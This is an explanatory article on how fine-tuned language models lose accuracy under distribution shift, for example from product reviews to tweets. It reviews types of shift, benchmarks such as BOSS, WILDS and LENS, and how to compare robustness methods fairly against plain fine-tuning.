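# Robustness methods for fine-tuned language models under realistic distribution shift

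## Fine-tuning and distribution shift

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on examples of one task. Distribution shift is a difference between those examples and the text the model handles afterwards. Fine-tuned models often lose accuracy under such a shift, and robustness methods are changes to the training procedure meant to limit this loss.

Suppose a firm that sells household goods has 30,000 product reviews and converts each star rating into a negative, neutral or positive label. It fine-tunes a model to predict the label from the text, then runs the model on tweets about its products. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a closely similar case in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They fine-tuned T5-large, a model of about 740 million parameters, on Amazon reviews. The model correctly labelled 90.94% of unseen Amazon reviews and 49.90% of tweets.

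### From a pretrained model to a classifier

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a neural network to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large general body of text. Through this training, the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) come to encode a good deal about language. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading models now have more than a trillion weights and train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Later training uses far less data, which usually covers a much narrower range.

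To make a classifier, the firm attaches a new output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a text into a probability for each label. It then adjusts the weights to make the average error on its reviews small. Write $x_i$ for the text of review $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $n$ for the number of reviews and $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. Plain fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

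$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The loss $L$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The formula for $\hat{R}$ does not include tweets. Statisticians call $\hat{R}$ the empirical risk, so much of the literature calls plain fine-tuning empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

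Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines work, LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute if the settings are right. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so models that are equally accurate on reviews may not be equally accurate on tweets.

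The firm could also prompt a general-purpose model without changing its weights. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction and the tweet. In-context learning adds a few worked examples before the tweet, such as four reviews with their labels. Prompting seems to tie the model less closely to its source data, though shift can still be a problem because the worked examples also come from a particular source. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on sentiment in several kinds of review. The average score of their best fine-tuned model, with 435 million parameters, fell from 95.5 within a domain to 91.7 across domains, while that of GPT-4 with four examples fell from 95.2 to 94.7.

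### What can change between training and use

Think of each source of text as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over texts $X$ and labels $Y$. It fixes which texts turn up, which labels turn up, and which go together. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one for the same task. For the firm, new reviews from its own site are ID and tweets are OOD. Distribution shift is simply the inequality

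$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y).$$

The joint distribution factors as either $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$ or $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$, and the textbook kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the texts change but the right label for any given text does not. Tweets are shorter than reviews and full of hashtags, yet "this kettle is a joy" is positive in either. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) built a nearly pure case by having news articles rewritten as social media posts while keeping the topic labels. For sentiment, they had a language model rewrite each unfamiliar text to resemble the Amazon reviews that a BERT classifier had trained on, then averaged the classifier's predictions over the original and the rewrites. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.12 points over three out-of-distribution datasets,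 including tweets. Some of that gain may come from the averaging, but the result suggests that style accounts for part of the accuracy lost under shift, though probably not most of it.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the texts within each label stay the same. Suppose, leaving neutral texts aside, that 80% of the reviews are positive but only 30% of the tweets are, because people mostly tweet at companies to complain. Suppose also that unhappy customers are twice as likely as happy ones to write a particular lukewarm text. Among reviews, the odds that this text is positive are $4\times\tfrac12=2$, or 67%. Among tweets, they are $\tfrac37\times\tfrac12\approx0.21$, or 18%, so the best guess for the same text changes from positive to negative.

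Concept shift is a change in what the label means for a given text. The firm's neutral reviews are three-star reviews, which tend to mix praise and complaint, whereas a person labelling tweets may use "neutral" for a tweet with no opinion in it at all. Sentiment140, a well-known collection of tweets, has a real case inside it. As *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) explains, 1.6 million of its tweets take their labels from the emoticons their writers used, and another 359 have labels from human readers. A sarcastic smile makes a complaint "positive" in the large set and, most likely, negative in the small one. (The two sets also cover different subjects, so the texts shift as well.)

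These definitions overlap. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define concept shift, which they also call semantic shift, as any change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Taken literally, this definition also covers the label-shift example above, where the probability of "positive" given the same text fell from 67% to 18%. Real shifts usually combine several types, and the drop from 90.94 to 49.90 does not show which types contributed to it.

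Practitioners therefore tend to sort shifts by their source. The most common is a new domain, meaning a different labelled source of data, such as another website or product category. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) used metadata to split Yelp reviews by cuisine, so that a model could be trained on one kind of restaurant and tested on another. A new domain does not always reduce performance. The Amazon classifier of Yuan and colleagues reached 92.69% on IMDb film reviews, though that set is easier because it has no neutral class. Shifts also come from new time periods, which bring products that did not exist when the training reviews were written and words whose tone has changed.

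Sometimes only the mix of groups changes, which can lower overall accuracy even though the model's accuracy on each group stays the same. If a classifier is right on 95% of texts in standard English and 70% of texts in a regional dialect, its overall accuracy is 92.5% when a tenth of the texts are in dialect and 82.5% when half are.

The last practical kind of shift is a shortcut that stops working. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, classify shortcuts separately from new domains and give the example "Jonny's movies are great". A model that has learned to rely on the name may get the label wrong when the sentence is about Cathy. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes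 two cases that researchers use as test beds. In MultiNLI, a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "not" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, mentions of gender or race correlate with the label "toxic". A model that relies on these mentions makes its mistakes on comments about particular groups, so the shortcut is hard to separate from the group mix.

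### Why a low training loss does not settle the matter

Suppose "refund" appears in most of the firm's negative reviews and in hardly any positive ones. Rule A classifies reviews by their words of praise and complaint, while rule B checks for "refund" and a few similar words. Suppose both get 92% of the reviews right, with the same average loss. On Twitter, customers thank the firm for a quick refund about as often as they demand one, so rule A might keep 85% accuracy there while rule B drops to about 50%. The rules do equally well on the training objective and on held-out reviews, so neither measure gives a reason to prefer A. Which rule a network ends up closer to depends on its pretraining and on details of the optimisation, which $\hat{R}$ does not measure.

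More reviews would not help with this. As the sample size $n$ grows, the average loss on the sampled reviews becomes a better estimate of the expected loss on all reviews, $\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}[L]$. The firm wants to estimate the expected loss on tweets, $\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}[L]$, and the difference between the two expected losses does not depend on $n$.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, turned this reasoning into a measurement. With $S$ as the familiar test set, $S'$ as the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ as the distributions behind them, they split the difference in loss into three parts:

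$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The outer terms are the bias from years of reusing one test set and the sampling error in the new one. The middle term is the distribution shift. To isolate it, they returned to SQuAD, a dataset where models answer questions by marking a span of a Wikipedia passage, and repeated its construction on new text, giving the human question writers nearly the same instructions. The scores of more than 100 existing models barely changed on new Wikipedia passages, so test-set reuse had little effect. Scores fell on text from other sources, by an average of 3.8 points of F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

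Amazon reviews may be harder to answer questions about, but that explains at most a small part of the models' drop. Miller and colleagues answered about a thousand questions per test set themselves, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Calderon and colleagues raise the concern about difficulty more generally. If a model falls from 90 to 75 in a new domain, but a model trained in that domain would reach 80, the shift accounts for only 5 of the 15 points lost.

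Those were models of the BERT generation, with a few hundred million parameters. Larger pretraining runs have since improved robustness, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still describes modern language models as vulnerable to many of the shifts that occur in production. Small fine-tuned classifiers also remain in use and have much the same weakness. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), fine-tuned ModernBERT and RoBERTa models did best on product text from the retailer Flipkart when the data were clean and plentiful, but degraded sharply when the test inputs were perturbed.

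A fine-tuned model's confidence is not a reliable sign that it is performing worse under distribution shift. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text that matched or beat specialised detectors on in-distribution data, but its performance dropped on held-out domains. On 10,000 texts from those domains, 99.4% of its predicted probabilities were still below 0.05 or above 0.95.

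### Natural, synthetic and adversarial tests

The move from reviews to tweets is a natural shift because nobody altered the tweets to test a model. A synthetic shift comes from deliberate edits, such as inserting typos into the firm's own reviews. An adversarial attack searches for an edit that makes a particular model fail, perhaps by swapping in synonyms until the model's prediction changes from "positive" to "negative". Some papers, including *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), count attacks as a type of synthetic shift. It is useful to separate them because an attack measures something close to worst-case performance, while a typo test measures average performance.

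Robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. Adding typos to a review doesn't change its length, its topics or the convention that three stars means neutral, so training a model to ignore typos leaves it as dependent on the word "refund" as before. Conversely, a model can do well on typical tweets and still fail when an attacker tries hundreds of edits on a single tweet.

The broadest evidence comes from images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites this finding and notes that the link between the two had not yet been studied systematically for text. Some text evidence points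 the same way. Miller and colleagues ran an attack that appends distracting sentences to the passage and keeps whichever version reduces the model's performance most. Scores on the original test predicted scores under this attack less well ($R^2$ of 0.73) than they predicted scores on the natural test sets (0.89 to 0.99).

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters and tested them in several ways. For 14 popular pairs of training set and OOD test set, at least one model with over 90% ID accuracy lost no more than 3 points. Yet models that recognised duplicate questions with over 89% accuracy scored as low as 51% on very simple checks of the same skill. Sentiment classifiers did well on specially constructed hard examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured 49.90% on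 tweets. The two results do not conflict, because the training data differed, but the first alone would be badly misleading about performance on Twitter.

The same caution applies to prompts. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), prompted models' accuracy at classifying film reviews varied across the three prompt formats tried, and fine-tuning with one of the formats removed that gap. The reviews were of the same kind throughout, so the result concerns robustness to the wording of the prompt, whereas the firm's problem is the wording of the tweets.

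### What a method has to show

Suppose plain fine-tuning gives a firm 91% accuracy on reviews and 50% on tweets, while a vendor's method gives 80% and 49%. The vendor's method shrinks the drop from 41 points to 31, but it is less accurate on both. Taori and colleagues found something similar in image experiments. Models trained to resist attacks scored on average 6.7 points better on difficult video frames than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but ResNet-50 models trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without that training.

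A second vendor offers 93% accuracy in distribution (ID) and 52% on tweets. The two-point gain on tweets is real, but a slightly better pretrained model with plain fine-tuning might have matched it. Researchers therefore also look for effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy above what plainly fine-tuned models with the same ID accuracy would reach. The firm may not care where the gain came from, but it should if the method costs more than the better model.

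Plain fine-tuning is also a stronger baseline than its simplicity suggests. Yuan and colleagues tested five well-known robustness methods against it and found no significant overall improvement. Any method should therefore be judged by whether it labels more test tweets correctly than plain fine-tuning does, when both start from the same pretrained model, train on the same reviews, and have their settings chosen without looking at the test tweets. The gain should also be larger than the variation between training runs.

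## Choosing test data that reflect a realistic shift

The choice of test texts partly determines whether a method seems to beat plain fine-tuning. The firm with the household-goods reviews can choose easily because it knows its model will label tweets about its products, and it can collect some. Researchers who want results that hold beyond one firm have to choose among public datasets, and their choice can determine whether distribution shift seems to be a problem at all.

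### The BOSS procedure

Yuan and colleagues set explicit rules for choosing datasets and used them to build BOSS, a benchmark suite with five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, NLI, named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and SQuAD-style extractive question answering. Each task has one training dataset and three OOD test datasets. The training set should be large and diverse, so that the model has a fair chance to learn the task. The test sets should come from sources unlike the training set and unlike each other. Priority then goes to the remaining candidates that cause large drops in performance.

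For sentiment, they collected public datasets and discarded those from before the 2010s, which left seven. They then aligned the labels by mapping one star to negative, three stars to neutral and five stars to positive, and discarded reviews with two or four stars.

The researchers then chose Amazon reviews as the training set. IMDb (film reviews) and DSC (product reviews) have no neutral class, so a model trained on either could not learn to predict it. SemEval (tweets) and SST (single sentences from film reviews) have fewer than 10,000 training examples per class. The researchers preferred Amazon to Yelp because Amazon's reviews cover 29 product categories, and they kept 10,000 reviews per class.

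To compare sources, they used SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They averaged the vectors within each dataset and took the cosine of the angle between two averages, $\bar v_A$ and $\bar v_B$:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=100\times\frac{\bar v_A\cdot\bar v_B}{\lVert\bar v_A\rVert\,\lVert\bar v_B\rVert}.$$

Finally, they fine-tuned T5-large on the Amazon reviews and ran it on every candidate.

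| Test dataset | Texts | Classes | Average length (words) | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 3 | 55 | 100 | 90.94 | training set |
| DSC | product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63 | none |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69 | none |
| Yelp | Yelp reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25 | none |
| SST | film-review sentences | 3 | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16 | OOD test |
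| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90 | OOD test |
| DynaSent | adversarial sentences | 3 | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38 | OOD test |

BOSS takes at most one dataset per source, so it could include only one of the film-review datasets IMDb and SST. It uses SST because SST is less similar to Amazon and caused a larger drop in performance. Many earlier papers trained on either IMDb or SST and tested on the other. The similarity between IMDb and SST is 84.62, almost as high as the 86.02 between Amazon and DSC, which also consists of Amazon product reviews. IMDb has longer texts than SST, but both contain film reviews, so good performance on IMDb after training on SST is weak evidence of how a model would perform on tweets.

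### How the choice changes the result

This T5-large model averages 92.5% accuracy on DSC, IMDb and Yelp, slightly higher than its accuracy on unseen Amazon reviews. On the three datasets in BOSS, it averages 57.5%, where random guessing among three labels would give 33%. A researcher who tested it only on DSC, IMDb and Yelp would naturally conclude that fine-tuned sentiment models hardly suffer from distribution shift.

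DynaSent has a higher similarity score with Amazon than Yelp or IMDb does, yet it produces the lowest accuracy in the table. An average vector mostly reflects what the texts are about and leaves out how plainly they express an opinion. A low score is therefore decent evidence that two datasets have different subject matter, but a model may still transfer poorly between datasets with a high score.

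### What a large drop can contain

The main objection to BOSS is that it chooses datasets by the size of the accuracy drop, which can come from deliberately difficult examples, labels that mean different things across datasets, or annotation mistakes as well as from distribution shift. In their survey of text classification, Yang and colleagues treat annotation noise and differing label sets as separate kinds of variation from a change of domain, but a single accuracy figure combines their effects.

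DynaSent combines sentences that models found hard with sentences that people wrote with a model in the loop. Its similarity to Yelp is 88.99, so the two datasets seem to have much the same subject matter, and a change of topic can hardly explain why the Amazon model scores 89.25% on Yelp but 47.38% on DynaSent. The search for hard sentences probably explains much of this 42-point difference, and length may explain some of the rest. Texts in all three OOD sets average 20 words or fewer, while those in every dataset the model handled well average more than 50. Short texts give less evidence about the writer's opinion, so even a model trained on tweets would probably score lower on tweets than the Amazon model scores on reviews.

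The label alignment may also widen the gap. Dropping two- and four-star reviews removed many borderline cases from the Amazon test set. Yuan and colleagues similarly split SST's scores into five bins and dropped two of them, but the tweets kept their borderline cases.

Six of the 15 OOD datasets in BOSS are adversarial or machine-generated. Yuan and colleagues included some of these despite their own rule that datasets should come from dissimilar sources. AdvCivil, which they made by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from the toxicity training set, has a similarity of 95.17 to that set. AdversarialQA has a similarity of 96.29 to its training set, SQuAD. They left out the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon passages that Miller and colleagues had collected for SQuAD-style questions, because the model still scored 89.02 F1 on them, compared with 93.14 on SQuAD. It seems to me that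 a benchmark for measuring how much realistic shifts reduce performance should include those passages rather than the adversarial datasets.

Researchers who develop robustness methods have good reason to choose hard datasets, since a test on which every model scores 92% cannot separate a good method from a useless one. But because BOSS selects for hard datasets, a drop on it does not estimate how much performance a typical deployed model loses.

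Selecting test data with one model also affects comparisons between models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 "adversary" models to filter easy examples out of evaluation data, and stronger adversaries left harder tests. In smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, both now in BOSS, the score of the model used as the adversary fell disproportionately. BOSS used T5-large to choose whole datasets rather than single examples. This is a milder filter, but it could still put T5 models at some disadvantage against other model families.

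### Separating shift from difficulty

A better control is the one behind Calderon and colleagues' concern about difficulty: a model trained in the target domain. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, set out how to apply it. Write $A(P\to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on source $P$ and tested on source $Q$, with $R$ for reviews and $T$ for tweets. Then

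$$A(R\to R)-A(R\to T)=\underbrace{A(R\to R)-A(T\to T)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(T\to T)-A(R\to T)}_{\text{cost of the shift}}.$$

Most papers report only the difference between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the shifted one, which can overstate the loss caused by the shift or hide it. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters, on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. A model trained on the clothing reviews scored 83.0% on that category. The shift had therefore lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, but the first comparison hid this loss because the clothing reviews were easier to classify. The same comparison with a category-specific model gave a loss of 2.0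 points for pet supplies and little or none for many other categories, although some of the category-specific models had less training data, so the comparison may understate the loss.

The full control would need as many labelled tweets as reviews, and the firm is unlikely to have that many. As an alternative that needs fewer labelled tweets, Koh and colleagues suggest replacing part of the review training data with tweets, keeping the total the same, and testing on the remaining tweets. Because the resulting model has to fit both sources, this may underestimate what training on tweets alone would achieve, but it does check that one model can handle both.

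Measured with the same control, the losses caused by the passage of time are small. A BERT-base model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points worse on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on those later years. On Yelp, the largest loss was 3.1 points. Any company that keeps a review classifier running will encounter these natural shifts, but Koh and colleagues left them out of the main benchmark because they wanted shifts that cause substantial drops. The main WILDS benchmark, like BOSS, is therefore selected for harmful shifts. However, the WILDS appendices report several shifts that turned out to be harmless, and practitioners need those results too to judge how often shift matters.

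### Other benchmark designs

The shifts in WILDS mostly come from metadata, such as who wrote a text. For its Amazon dataset, models are trained on reviews from one set of customers and tested on reviews from others, and the score is the accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile. Plain fine-tuning scored 53.8% on this measure, compared with 71.9% on average. The CivilComments score is the worst accuracy over groups of comments that mention particular identities. Plain fine-tuning scored 56.0% on the worst group, compared with 92.2% on average. Py150 tests code completion on unfamiliar repositories, where plain fine-tuning scored 67.9%, compared with 75.4% on held-out code from familiar ones.

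The Amazon and CivilComments figures compare a bad case with an average, so they do not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves to a new source. Part of such a gap can also be noise. In a Yelp experiment with 25 test reviews per reviewer, Koh and colleagues measured 71.5% average accuracy and 56.0% at the 10th percentile. If the model had been equally accurate for every reviewer, the 10th percentile would still have been 60.1%, so chance could account for about 11 of the 15.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile.

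*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data of GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and adds 15 OOD test datasets with the same types of label. For example, a model trained on film-review sentences is tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Across 21 models, scores fell by an average of 20.05% in relative terms. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 on GLUE to 74.62 on the OOD sets. People who had seen only instructions and a few examples from the training dataset scored 81.3 on samples of the OOD sets. The model was 14.6 points below its GLUE score but only 6.7 below the human score, so a human baseline is a useful rough check on difficulty when nobody can train on the target data. Yuan and colleagues object that GLUE-X selects datasets by popularity, and the film-review example supports this objection.

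In question answering, the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019) tested extractive models on distributions they had not trained on. Its datasets share a format in which every answer is a span of the passage. This avoids most of the label mismatch found in sentiment data, although the style of question still varies. *Wild-Time* (2022) collects seven datasets with natural shifts over time. Its Eval-Stream protocol assesses incremental learning, where a model keeps training as new data arrive, so it suits a firm that plans to retrain regularly. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026) still names BOSS and GLUE-X as the benchmarks that advanced the field for language.

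### LENS: shifts in real user prompts

All of these benchmarks have reference answers to score against, but people who fine-tune chat models usually have only a log of prompts and responses. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) describes LENS, a test built for this situation. It uses WildChat, a collection of prompts from people who received free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share their data. After filtering, 479,000 English prompts remained, each with the model's response, a timestamp, an anonymised IP address and an approximate location.

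They split these prompts by time, user group and geography. They divided the timeline into 12 equal buckets, which they call months, then trained on prompts up to a given month and tested on a later one. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day, then trained on one group and tested on another. They did the same with nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 192 pairs of training and test data, with 27 distinct training sets. They used LoRA to fine-tune three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each training set, producing 81 models. Each run used 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, with the OpenAI responses as the target answers.

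Every setting compared the model fine-tuned on shifted data with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data that included the target month, group or place. Both answered 100 target prompts that the oracle had not trained on, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The main result, an average loss of 73%, is the share of these comparisons that the model trained on shifted data lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model that was very slightly worse on every prompt would lose 100% of its comparisons and might still serve its users well.

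The right reference point for a model's loss rate is the rate expected between two equally good models, not zero. Two such models would split the decided comparisons evenly, so each would lose between 41% and 45% of all comparisons if the judge declared as many ties as it did in the experiment.

| Axis | Settings | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied | Expected loss rate for equal models |
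|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | about 41% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | about 45% |
| Geography | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | about 45% |

When the shift was over time, the models did only slightly worse than the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum report that losses tend to grow with the lag between training and use, which is plausible. But with 100 prompts per setting, chance alone produces a spread of about 5 points, roughly the spread they found between the time settings, so the result for any single setting is weak evidence. The design also reduces the contrast between models and oracles, because their training data overlap. An oracle for month 7 trains on months 0 to 7, so about half of its data comes from the same months as that of a model trained on months 0 to 3, and only about an eighth comes from month 7.

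Loss rates for user groups and places are much higher and harder to interpret. MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts through their vectors and approaches 1 when they match, averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat. By this measure, user groups differed least of the three axes, yet the models lost 87% of comparisons. A model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts, with a MAUVE of 0.54. The time settings had the same average MAUVE, but models lost 44% of comparisons there. The shift measured by MAUVE therefore does not explain why loss rates differ so much between the axes.

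The losses cannot simply come from some groups having better data, because each group and place served as both a source of training data and a target. A judge that favored one answer position is also an unlikely cause. Seegmiller and Preum instructed the judge to ignore the order of the answers but do not report running each pair in both orders. However, a strong position preference should also have appeared in the time settings, unless the order differed there. Near-duplication is a more promising explanation. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but heavy users often sent the same template with new details, so some oracles may have trained on close copies of the test prompts. Language may also contribute to the geographic losses, since one of the published Paris examples is in French despite the filter for English.

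Even so, a win rate of 1 or 2% is extreme for two models that share a base and differ only in a few thousand training prompts. A useful control would run the same contest between models trained on two random samples. Seegmiller and Preum give such a baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. LENS has more realistic data than BOSS because nobody chose the prompts for their difficulty, but I would not use 73% to estimate how much worse a deployed model gets.

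### When the test was already in pretraining

Public test sets also become less reliable with every new model, because a dataset that has been online for years may be in the pretraining data, possibly with its labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say which of their datasets are really OOD for a large language model. In their results, GPT-3.5-turbo without any examples in its prompt scored 85.63% on Amazon reviews, below the fine-tuned T5-large, but 68.33% on the SemEval tweets, where T5-large scored 49.90%. GPT-3.5-turbo may generalise better, or its training data may have included the tweets, which come from a 2016 competition, years before the model was trained.

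The meaning of a test score depends on what the pretraining data contained. If they included old tweets without labels, the model is familiar with the style of Twitter and would have the same advantage in deployment. But if they included the test tweets with their labels, a high score may reflect memorization, which would not help on new tweets.

Starting every method from the same pretrained model makes the comparison fairer, because all of them begin with the same memorised answers. Some unfairness may remain, because a method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values could preserve memorised answers that plain fine-tuning overwrites, and so look more robust than it is.

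According to Yuan and colleagues, only a shift in time can be confirmed for these models, so the test data should postdate the pretraining data. The firm can meet this condition by collecting tweets written after its base model's training cut-off, labelling them under the firm's own definition of "neutral" and keeping them off the internet. With a thousand of these tweets, it could measure an accuracy near 50% to within about 3 percentage points. If the model did far better on SemEval than on the new tweets, possible causes would include contamination and differences in subject and labelling.

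## Measuring whether a method beats plain fine-tuning

A fair test compares a robustness method with plain fine-tuning using the same pretrained model, the same training data and an untouched OOD test set. The experimenter also tunes plain fine-tuning well, gives the method the same number of tuning trials, trains both versions with several random seeds, and reports ID and OOD scores together. Skipping any of these steps can make a method that contributes nothing appear to help.

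### Equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, or training on several domains to do well on an unseen one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight of them with plain training under equal conditions. Their test bed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings and kept the best. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, so that one lucky search would not decide the result, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

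Tuned plain training beat the best published result on all four datasets where the two were compared. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Part of this advantage came from a larger network and stronger data augmentation, which might also have improved the older methods. A fairer comparison gives every method the same network and augmentation. Averaged over the seven datasets, plain training then scored 67.0% and the best specialised method 67.2%.

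Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction for language models in *Learning Rate Matters*. Of the 64 papers they examined on LoRA and its variants, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, the number that scales each training step. When they tuned the learning rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the best scores were within about 1 to 2% of each other.

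Their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics show how comparing methods at one fixed learning rate can mislead. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts its correction from the main directions of the pretrained weight matrix. With 64 examples per training step and a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA scored 13.7% and ordinary LoRA 9.1%. At a rate of 0.0011, LoRA led by 19.8% to 15.5%. With each at its own best rate, the scores were 20.7% and 20.5%. A paper that used one shared rate could therefore have reported a lead of more than four points for either method. These benchmarks did not test distribution shift, but the same mistake is possible with any robustness method that alters the optimisation.

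Equal tuning means giving each method the same number of trials over a range of settings that suits it. The number of trials matters because the best of many is usually better than a typical one. Suppose that scores across settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the experimenter can reliably pick out the best setting. The best of 20 trials then lies on average 1.9 points above the mean, so a method with 20 trials would beat an equally good baseline with one trial by an average of nearly 2 points.

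### Choosing settings without target data

The experimenter needs a score to choose among the trials. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules, which the firm with the product reviews could apply as follows.

- Hold back some reviews from every product category and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the target resembles the training data.
- Leave out each product category in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted categories. Then retrain on all categories. This assumes that the target is one more domain of the same general kind, and Twitter is hardly another product category.
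- Choose the settings that do best on a validation set of labelled tweets. Researchers call this oracle selection, because in domain generalisation nobody is supposed to have labelled target data.

Oracle selection can change whether a method appears to beat plain training. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain, and the link is reversed in one. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, scored 70.2% there with oracle selection, against 58.5% for plain training. When the researchers chose settings on held-back training data instead, it scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. Some settings let the method learn something useful, but results on the training domains did not show which ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalisation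 method as incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

They also limited their own use of the oracle by evaluating each method on the target validation set only 20 times, once per combination of settings, and by not using that set to decide when to stop training. Researchers who check the OOD test score after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and report the best one evaluate on target data many more times. A firm, though, can legitimately use a few hundred labelled tweets to choose settings, provided that plain fine-tuning gets the same tweets and the final test uses different ones.

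### Variation between random seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MultiNLI. The runs differed only in the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out MultiNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

They then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that treat word overlap as evidence that one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so a comparison of two single runs could have shown a gain of 60 points even if neither run used a robustness method.

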